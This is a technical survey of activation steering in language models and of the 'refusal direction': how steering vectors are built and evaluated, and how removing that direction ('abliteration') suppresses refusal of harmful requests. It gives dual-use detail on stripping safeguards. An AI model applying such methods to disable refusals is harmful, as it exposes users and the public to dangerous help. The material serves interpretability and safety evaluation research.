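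They compared this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, for four of the seven behaviours they tested.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
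| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Making up facts | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Adding the vector to the prompt strengthened five of the seven behaviours and slightly weakened the other two, including sycophancy. The test questions have the same format as the ones used to produce the vectors, which probably improves the vectors' results. The researchers also tried only a few prompts.

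They also report that steering had little effect on general knowledge. On two-option MMLU questions, the unsteered model assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions assigned it between 0.57 and 0.65. But guessing would score about 0.5, so the worst steered version lost almost half of the unsteered model's margin over guessing.

### Building a vector for concision

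Concision is a harmless trait that is easy to recognise in text. To build a vector for it, the engineer writes pairs of prompts that are alike except that one calls for a short answer and the other for a long one. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour in their study of side effects and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. If *h*ᵢ⁺ is the activation for the concise prompt in pair *i*, *h*ᵢ⁻ is the activation for the long one, and there are *N* pairs, the average difference and the steering vector are

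*m* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻), and *v* = *m* / ‖*m*‖.

The program then adds the vector to the activation *h* as in the earlier formula, but with an extra factor *n*:

*h*′ = *h* + α × *n* × *v*,

where *n* is the average length of the activations at that layer. The strength α is then a fraction of the normal size of an activation. Suppose there are three pairs and the activations have only two entries.

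| Pair | Concise | Long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 4) | (2, 3) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 8) | (2, 2) | (4, 6) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

The average difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Activation addition uses a single pair, and here the first and second pairs would have given vectors about 45 degrees apart. Averaging cancels some of what is specific to each pair.

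Now suppose that activations at this layer have an average length of 10, and that two unrelated prompts produce (6, 8) and (8, −6), which are perpendicular. With α = 0.2, steering adds (1.6, 1.2) to each, giving (7.6, 9.2) and (9.6, −4.8). Both move 2 units towards concision and remain about 77 degrees apart. With α = 2, steering adds (16, 12), giving (22, 20) and (24, 6), which are only 28 degrees apart. Later layers rescale each vector before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. Very strong steering therefore gives them similar inputs whatever the prompt was, which probably helps explain why heavily steered models stray from the question.

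Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the concise prompts were also more formal, the vector would make the model more formal too. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by answer letter in the multiple-choice format, so an engineer who uses this format has to vary which letter goes with the behaviour.

The engineer also has to decide which text to record activations from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists three common options: the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, and the answer alone. For each, the engineer can use the activation at the last token or average over all tokens. Two vectors with the same label may therefore come from quite different activations.

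### Learned vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

An engineer can also train a steering vector by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting only the vector to make the desired responses more likely. Some methods train a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token, and others train a second network that produces a vector from a written description of the trait. Training takes more computation than subtraction, but it accounts for the vector's effect on the output.

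A sparse autoencoder supplies ready-made directions. It is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, and an engineer can add one of these to the activations. In a 2024 public demonstration, Anthropic used such a feature to make its model Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Even if a feature is active when a concept appears in the text, adding it may not make the model produce that concept.

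### Test inputs, strengths, controls and baselines

Steering can change a trait only on prompts whose answers can show more or less of it. For instance, a concision vector can't make answers shorter if every correct answer is a single word. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts from six settings, including vague requests ("Book me a flight"), angry messages to customer support and borderline-harmful questions.

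New kinds of input can also make side effects worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a set of tests that includes steering with English examples and then prompting in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-2-2B, the intended effect was almost the same in the new languages, at 0.31 points on a two-point scale. But the loss of relevance to the user's question grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. An evaluator who checked only whether the intended effect carried over would have missed these larger losses.

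Testing a method at a single strength can also mislead. The method may look weak only because the strength was too low, or harmful only because it was too high. Strength values are also not comparable between methods or models. Even after Ong and colleagues scaled α to the size of the activations, the usable range was about ten times wider in Qwen2.5-7B than in the two Gemma-3 models. Evaluators usually address this with a strength sweep, repeating the test at many strengths and plotting the side effects against the intended effect. They can then compare methods at strengths that produce the same intended effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 14 strengths for most methods.

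The sweep should include negative strengths. Some weak steering vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score, and reversing them removed the gain or made the score worse. If any small disturbance had helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too.

A random-direction control tests whether the direction of a steering vector matters. SteerScope builds this control from the same examples as difference-of-means steering but assigns them to the two groups at random. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference-of-means vector increased expression of the intended concept by 0.46 points and the control by 0.03. Two published methods, AUSteer and Spherical Steering, did no better than the control, although they might do better with other settings. The control vector should be as long as the real one, since a shorter vector disturbs the model less whatever its direction.

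Prompting and fine-tuning are the natural baselines because engineers would otherwise use them, but they also need careful setup. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on sycophantic multiple-choice answers, and its sycophancy in free text fell from 0.58 to zero on a ten-point scale, whereas their steering vector raised it to 1.26. But they did not tune the fine-tuning settings, so a better-trained baseline might have generalised to free text.

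### How too much strength shows in the text

As the steering strength increases, the trait usually becomes more noticeable at first. The answers then start to drift from the question, repeat phrases and use odd wording. At still higher strengths, the model may just repeat a single word. The measured effect can then fall because broken text no longer expresses the trait, so a low score at high strength does not mean that the vector is weak.

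Ong and colleagues used two automatic checks to find the highest usable strength for each vector. Steering could raise the text's perplexity, measured by the unsteered model, by at most 20%, and at least 30% of the content had to be unique. Perplexity alone could miss a repetitive answer, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Within the usable range, they generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths and fitted a straight line to the scores. If the average concision score rose steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.8 at the highest, they would record an effect of 0.8 points over the whole range.

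As steering gets stronger, answers can get worse well before they become nonsense. Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strengths they used after human readers and evaluations with GPT-4 both indicated a decline in quality. An evaluator should read some answers at the strength that users will get, because an average score can look acceptable even when the model fails completely on a few prompts.

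### AxBench

By 2025 there were many steering methods but no common test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several of them with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. A method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

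3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

or zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. A fluent answer without the concept gets zero, as does an incoherent answer that is full of it.

Prompting did best, averaging about 0.9. Sparse-autoencoder features scored about 0.2, less than a simple difference of means. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on separate prompts from those used for the final scores, so the results do not depend on picking the setting that happened to do best in the test. Five people also rated 30 answers each. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge was about as reliable as another person, although people agreed only moderately.

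In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later found that sparse-autoencoder features could come close to LoRA on AxBench if labelled examples were used to select and name the features. This suggests that the features in the original test were poorly chosen, though the need for labelled examples makes ready-made directions less appealing.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method that beat difference-of-means steering on AxBench by 0.36 to 0.47 points. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The method's own developers made the comparison, but the difference between the tests makes sense. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can be steered toward a topic, which an engineer can request in a one-sentence instruction. An instruction to be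 truthful is just as easy to write, but it may not stop the model from repeating a common misconception.

### SteerScope

AxBench measures only two side effects, lower relevance and lower fluency. SteerScope, released in October 2026, has 15 metrics, eleven of which measure side effects. It adds tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and over-refusal. Of the other four metrics, one measures the intended effect, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training examples. Yang, Jiang and colleagues used SteerScope to test 23 methods: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

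They measured the combined side effect by dividing each metric's loss by that metric's range and averaging the results. For example, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on a two-point scale counts as 0.2, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05. If the other nine metrics did not change, the combined side effect would be 0.25 / 11, or about 0.02.

In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had larger combined side effects. A-PSR, a trained method that acts at every layer, achieved one of the strongest steering results by learning to imitate the effect of a prompt. It raised concept expression in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points, but its combined side effect was 0.12.

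The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, with each method at a single strength. All three columns show changes from the unsteered model on two-point scales, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
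| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The result does not mean that prompting is always best. The one-sentence prompt had nearly the same effect as A-PSR but reduced the relevance of answers much more, so the wording of the prompt matters. The conclusion also depends somewhat on how much weight each side effect is given. Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics, and in more than 99.8% of draws, no method beat the better prompt on both counts. When they concentrated the weights on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. An engineer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore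 reasonably choose steering.

Another limit is that the researchers applied all the single-layer methods at the same layer, which may not have been the best one for each method. For some comparisons, they also chose the steering strengths using the same prompts on which they reported results, though their main finding covers the whole range of strengths.

Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The overall gain from prompting and the gain from A-PSR each rose by about 0.2 points between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions, so these results don't suggest that size alone favours either method. However, two small models from one family are weak evidence about much larger ones.

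### Forecasting side effects

SteerScope requires running the steered model thousands of times. Ong and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether an engineer could predict the side effects beforehand. They checked the forecasts against the side effects they had measured in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, which appeared in 33% to 50% of pairs.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points and initiative by 0.90 points on a four-point scale. Both drops are unsurprising when answers get shorter, but they would matter in a tutoring program. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the elaborate-or-terse pattern.

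Many effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

A common shortcut is to compare two steering vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. This similarity is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it cannot predict asymmetric effects, including opposite ones. Across the three models, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and the best measure differed between models.

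Ong and colleagues instead treat the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently in their forecasts. They use a matrix *W* and a linear probe *r*, both fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers. The matrix predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. The probe is a list of numbers used to estimate, from the later activation, how strongly a behaviour is present. For a steering vector *v*, the forecast is the dot product of *r* and *Wv*.

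If the concision vector is (0.8, 0.6) and *W* has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), then *W* turns the vector into (0.8, −1.0). If the probe for empathy is (0.5, 1), its dot product with this result is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the forecast is that steering towards concision will reduce empathy. Applying the probe to the original vector would give 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, a forecast of increased empathy. *W* can reverse the forecast because it estimates how the intervening layers change the steering vector.

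For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always predicting the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of the pairs it ranked highest, which was not significantly different statistically from the new method. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all the effects of a vector, and it also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector of their own.

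The forecasts are less useful for finding the largest effects. The top tenth of predicted pairs included only 18% to 23% of the pairs in the top tenth of measured effects. The size of an effect depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes in general, which an engineer learns only by steering the model. Engineers can use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but not to rule out other side effects.

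All these results depend on scores given by a language model. A second model from another family largely agreed with the first. But when one of the researchers rated answers without seeing the scores, the agreement between the researcher's ratings and the model's scores met the study's own standard for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Reasons to steer

If prompting achieves the same result with fewer side effects, the main practical reason to steer is control over the strength. An engineer can make a model slightly or much more concise by changing one number. A prompt has no such setting, although different wordings can have stronger or weaker effects. Steering can also achieve more than a particular prompt does, and the two work together, as most of the Llama 2 results showed.

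Steering also avoids retraining. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on one processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The saving is greater when an engineer wants many traits, since each needs only one extra vector. In SteerScope, difference-of-means steering kept much of its effect with only a few examples, whereas LoRA and A-PSR needed more. However, steering requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models rarely allow.

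Steering also lets researchers test what a direction does. If a direction is merely correlated with a trait, adding it should not produce the trait. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors taken from the pretrained version of Llama 2 also steered the chat version, which suggests that post-training had left those representations partly intact. The researchers also propose using steering as a stress test, because a behaviour that appears after a small amount of steering might also appear in ordinary use.

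### When harmless steering weakens refusal

An engineer who steers for style or helpfulness may unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Ong and colleagues cite four studies, including one by Xiong and colleagues (2026), in which steering towards a particular output style or compliance with harmless requests also reduced safety behaviours such as refusal. This differs from steering along the refusal direction, where the engineer intends to change refusal.

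Their measurements suggest that the risk varies by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, much of the effect on safety behaviours tracked how elaborate the answers were, so even a concision vector might change how the model handles a risky request. In the Gemma models, this link was weaker. The prompts included borderline requests but no jailbreaks, so the results show how steering changes ordinary caution but not how well a steered model would resist an attack.

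A low cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal direction does not show that the vector is safe, although some engineers use this check to screen for the risk. In all three models, the similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Good results on other side effects are not enough either, because in SteerScope the methods that did best on most measures did not consistently cause the least over-refusal. An evaluator therefore has to test both harmful and harmless requests with the vector applied at the strength users will get.

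## The refusal direction and what its removal changes

Steering for style can weaken refusal by accident, but researchers have also looked for the direction that controls refusal itself. Much of this work builds on an experiment by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In every model, they found a direction in the activations whose removal suppressed refusal of harmful requests and whose addition caused refusal of harmless ones.

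Later researchers mostly accept this result but disagree about what it means. Some have found other directions that also control refusal. Others argue that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. How this disagreement is resolved affects what other changes an evaluator should expect in a model whose refusal direction has been removed.

### Removing the direction and adding it

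Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction using difference-in-means, which subtracts the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Different parts of the model gave different candidate directions, so they used a separate set of prompts to choose one.

Suppose the average activation is (9, 7) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (8, 6), so the refusal direction is *r* = (0.8, 0.6). To remove it, a program subtracts the projection of an activation *h* onto *r*:

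*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*.

A new harmful request with activation (7, 9) has a score of 11 along *r*. The program subtracts (8.8, 6.6), which leaves (−1.8, 2.4), with a score of zero. A harmless request with activation (2, 1) has a score of 2.2, so removal moves it a fifth as far. This is one reason removal can change the answers to harmful requests much more than the answers to harmless ones. In the opposite test, adding (8, 6) to the harmless request's activation gives (10, 7), which has a score of 12.2, slightly above the harmful average of 11.4.

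Removing the direction, like pruning, tests whether it is necessary for refusal, but refusals could also drop because the intervention damaged the model. Adding the direction tests whether it can make a model refuse requests it would normally answer. With the direction added, for example, one of the models refused to list the health benefits of yoga. But many directions might cause refusal when added, including some that the model never uses to refuse. A direction that passes both tests is much more likely to be part of how the model normally refuses.

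The two tests do not establish whether other directions would also pass them or what this direction represents. Because the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones, the direction could reflect danger, the intention to refuse, or anything else that separates the two groups. Arditi and colleagues therefore use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does and make no claim about its meaning.

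An engineer can make the same removal permanent by changing the weights that write to the residual stream, a method popularly called abliteration.

### General benchmarks and TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues also measured how the permanent version of the change affected other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on MMLU and 1.5 on the GSM8K mathematics questions, and it sometimes rose. For Llama-3-70B, MMLU accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8%.

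TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. Its scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found larger losses when they removed difference-in-means directions from seven models, with TruthfulQA scores falling by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then used gradient descent to find a different direction for each model, penalizing changes to the model's responses to harmless requests. Removing these directions lowered the scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. Some of the original loss was therefore due to the particular direction removed, not to suppressing refusal itself.

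Two abliterated models with similar refusal rates can differ in truthfulness. Stable scores on knowledge and mathematics tests are also weak evidence that a model's general outlook is unchanged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports changes in optimism among abliterated models.

### Several directions and cones

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether refusal has more than one direction by looking for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

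The regions they found are cones. Suppose the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, as does every mixture of them in non-negative amounts, such as (0.6, 0.8). Together these directions fill a quarter of the plane, which is a two-dimensional cone. The cone excludes negative amounts because they would push the model away from refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models. The number five therefore depends partly on how weak an effect one counts. But even a two-dimensional cone is enough to show that more than one direction can control refusal.

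The directions in a cone might still all reflect a single mechanism. Its basic directions are perpendicular, so removing one leaves an activation's scores along the others unchanged at that point in the model. But the removal can still change those scores in later layers, which compute new activations from the edited ones. When the researchers removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma-2-2B, the other became weaker in later layers.

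They then set a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally strong throughout the model. Several refusal directions passed. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, and removing several at once had more effect than removing one. These results are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are. The researchers also suppressed one of these directions by changing only the text of the prompt.

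The main weakness is the search method. Gradient descent is good at finding directions that produce a chosen response, whether or not the model normally relies on them. The researchers also used the same target responses for every search, all generated with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that they may have missed other regions.

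### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions differed considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for other kinds of refusal.

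When the researchers added these directions, however, the effects were nearly the same. They used a test set on which the unsteered model made the wrong choice half the time, both for requests it should refuse and for requests it should answer. With strong steering, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Accuracy stayed at about 50% because Gemma now rarely answered requests it should refuse, but refused almost all the requests it should answer.

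Similar results at such extremes are weak evidence, since any direction that works at all will end up near 100%. Joad and colleagues therefore also tested weaker steering, and most directions again raised correct refusals and over-refusal together. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed the Qwen model's refusal rates.

The wording did vary between directions. With one direction, the model stressed that it was not human. With others, it said briefly that it was confused, or warned that the request was illegal. An evaluator who counts only refusals would miss these differences.

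Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. On a pool of requests from different categories, removing a single category's direction reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of 33 cases, a much weaker effect than Arditi and colleagues describe. The mixture of categories probably explains part of the gap, since Arditi's group tested only harmful requests. The removal results also show why an experiment that only adds directions can give a misleading impression of how alike they are.

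### Why one direction can control many

These findings are compatible if a model represents reasons for refusing in many ways but combines them into one decision. Suppose an activation has three entries, one each for evidence that a request is violent, invades someone's privacy or is impossible to fulfil. A later layer adds the entries, and the model refuses if the total is above 3.

A harmless request starts at (0, 0, 0). Adding 6 to any one entry brings the total to 6, so the model refuses. The three directions are perpendicular, but adding any of them has the same effect on the decision.

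A request that invades someone's privacy might have activation (0, 6, 0). Removing the direction for violence leaves this activation unchanged, so the model still refuses. If an engineer instead removes the direction that the later layer reads, which is (1, 1, 1) divided by its length, this subtracts (2, 2, 2) and leaves (−2, 4, −2). The total is now zero, so the model answers. Removing one direction is enough to change the outcome because the decision depends only on the total, even though the reasons for refusing occupy three dimensions. The second entry is still the largest, so another part of the model could still use it to identify the request as one about privacy.

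Some evidence supports this picture, though real models are less tidy. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the refusal directions into features. They found a small core of features that many categories share, and others specific to a subject or style. The directions they rebuilt from these refusal features closely matched the originals, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

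Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that activations in four models varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions at the point where the model is about to reply. Within the request itself, the figure was above 33 in the three models for which the paper reports one. A decision that passes through so few dimensions should be easier to control with one direction. But having so few dimensions also makes the geometry harder to interpret, and Reblitz-Richardson warns that a standard test for moral content in an activation does not work at that point.

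Backup mechanisms can complicate removing the refusal direction, just as they can complicate pruning. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones.

### Not knowing and not being allowed

If safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge share a component, removing it could make a model less likely to decline questions it cannot answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this overlap in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. One prompt in a set might request the phone number of a made-up person, and another that of a real person. The model should refuse both, the first because no answer exists and the second to protect the person's privacy. The other two prompts were similar questions that it could properly answer.

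The researchers subtracted the activations for the answerable versions and compared the two resulting directions. At the layer where the directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models (an angle of 37 to 46 degrees). They were closer than most of the pairs that Joad and colleagues compared, perhaps because matching the prompts removed differences in topic and wording.

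A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

Classifiers can show that two patterns resemble each other, but not that removing one would affect the other. The evidence on removal comes from Joad and colleagues, who found that it eliminated many non-safety refusals but left many others intact. Tests of an abliterated model should therefore include questions about invented people and events, to check whether the model has become more likely to make up an answer.

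### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction is not how a model represents harm, even though it is found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Their evidence comes from comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of a few fixed tokens that follow it. The program adds these tokens to show that the model should now reply.

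The informative cases were those in which the model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When it answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last token added before the reply, they were more like those for other requests it answered. When it refused a harmless request, its activations first resembled those for other harmless requests, then became more like those for other requests it refused. Activations at the end of the request therefore mostly reflected harmfulness, while those just before the reply reflected what the model was about to do.

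This is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Adding a harmfulness direction to harmless requests caused refusals, just as adding the refusal direction did. To distinguish the two directions, they followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

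The first result is persuasive, because a direction that merely produced refusals would not have made the model say "Certainly". The second is more ambiguous. The model may answer "No" because it still judges the request harmless, but steering it towards refusal could also make the word "No" more likely. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* questioned whether answering "No" counted as a refusal. The reply was that the direction seems to elicit refusal words directly, and that it would be worth studying whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer.

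The harmfulness result has replicated in some models but not in others. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the test, steering changed 33% of the answers in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. An initial effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a repetition that matched the lengths of the vectors and compared them with random directions.

The separation also varies within a model. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal have nearly perpendicular directions at some layers but share a single axis at others. The link between them differs by model and type of request. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that strengthening the recognition of harm made stories darker without causing refusals, but made the model refuse requests for instructions. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the same kind of steering produced refusals in more than 93% of cases. Harmfulness and refusal can therefore be distinct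 but still linked, because recognising harm often causes a model to refuse.

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of its moral understanding a model uses when it refuses requests. The experiment took pairs of similar requests that drew opposite moral judgements and copied activations from one request to the other along a limited number of directions associated with moral content. In OLMo-3-7B, copying 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of that on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so adding more moral content did not reproduce more of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

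If these figures are right, refusal in OLMo depends on a fairly narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama depends on a much broader moral assessment. But the OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. The two models also differ in too many ways to say why their refusals would work differently.

### What remains after removal

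Removing the refusal direction adds no knowledge to a model. It subtracts part of an activation, so the altered model can use only what it learned in training. The model may comply with a request and still give a wrong or useless answer. Removal can still be dangerous if the original model was capable, because refusal may have been the main thing keeping users from dangerous knowledge it already had. An evaluator has to test what the model can do as well as whether it refuses.

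Some of what the model knows about harm may also predate its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through its training and found that its representation of moral content formed during pretraining. Post-training rotated that representation by about 40 degrees but did not rebuild it. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. That is about twice what chance would allow in the paper's comparison, so the pretrained model had at most a weak forerunner of it. Other evidence suggests that pretraining plays a larger role in refusal. Joad and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that pretrained models already refused some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also worked in them.

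Removing the refusal direction barely affected moral judgement in OLMo. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%. A simple classifier could still identify moral content from the activations without error. Reblitz-Richardson got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to about 60% even though its refusals only halved. Removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%, so general disturbance does not explain the loss. The loss is consistent with the finding that refusal in Llama draws on broader moral content. The harmful-answer study found similar damage after pruning the weights that support refusal.

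Other ways of weakening refusal can also leave a model's recognition of harmful requests intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. *HARC* reports that some jailbreaks suppress this signal while the model reads the prompt, but that it returns as the model writes its answer. Several groups hope to use such signals in defences.

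However, a model can still give a harmful answer when its activations already indicate danger. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their computation, describes 62 harmful prompts out of 200 for which this happened. A classifier that can detect harm from the activations shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. Similarly, an abliterated model may correctly label a request as harmful and then fulfil it, so an evaluator needs to test recognition and refusal separately.

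## Measuring refusal and harmful compliance

Reports on modified models often give a single refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. If an edit lowers that rate from 90% to 20%, the model may give harmful help in fewer than 80% of cases, because some of its responses may be useless or garbled. The rate also depends on which prompts the evaluator chose and how they recognised a refusal.

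### Four outcomes behind one rate

A model can refuse a harmful request, or it can comply usefully, with an answer that would help someone carry it out. It can also comply uselessly, with an answer that is vague, wrong or off topic, or produce broken text, such as one phrase repeated until the length limit.

| Model | Refusal | Useful compliance | Useless compliance | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
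| A | 20 | 65 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

Models A and B both have a refusal rate of 20%, but model A gives harmful help more than six times as often as model B. The edit to model B seems to have damaged its general abilities as well as its safeguards.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a real example of useless compliance. A model agreed enthusiastically to a harmful request and then printed only fragments of the request, yet two earlier automatic scorers rated the response a complete success. The researchers also tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

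Some responses are hard to classify. A model may decline and then answer, or add a warning to a full set of instructions. A length limit can also hide how a response would have ended. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited ten open-weight models in several ways to suppress refusal and capped each response at 512 tokens. About 66% of the non-refusals reached that limit. In the main part of the study, a classifier rated only 75% of the non-refusals as harmful, so counting them all as harmful compliance would have overstated the harm.

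### What four benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Requests | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful | How specific and convincing the answers are |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful, some with documents or images | How often the model does what the request asks |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless, on matching topics | How often jailbreaks succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless requests |
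| XSTest | 250 harmless with alarming wording, 200 harmful | How often the model refuses fully, refuses partly or complies |

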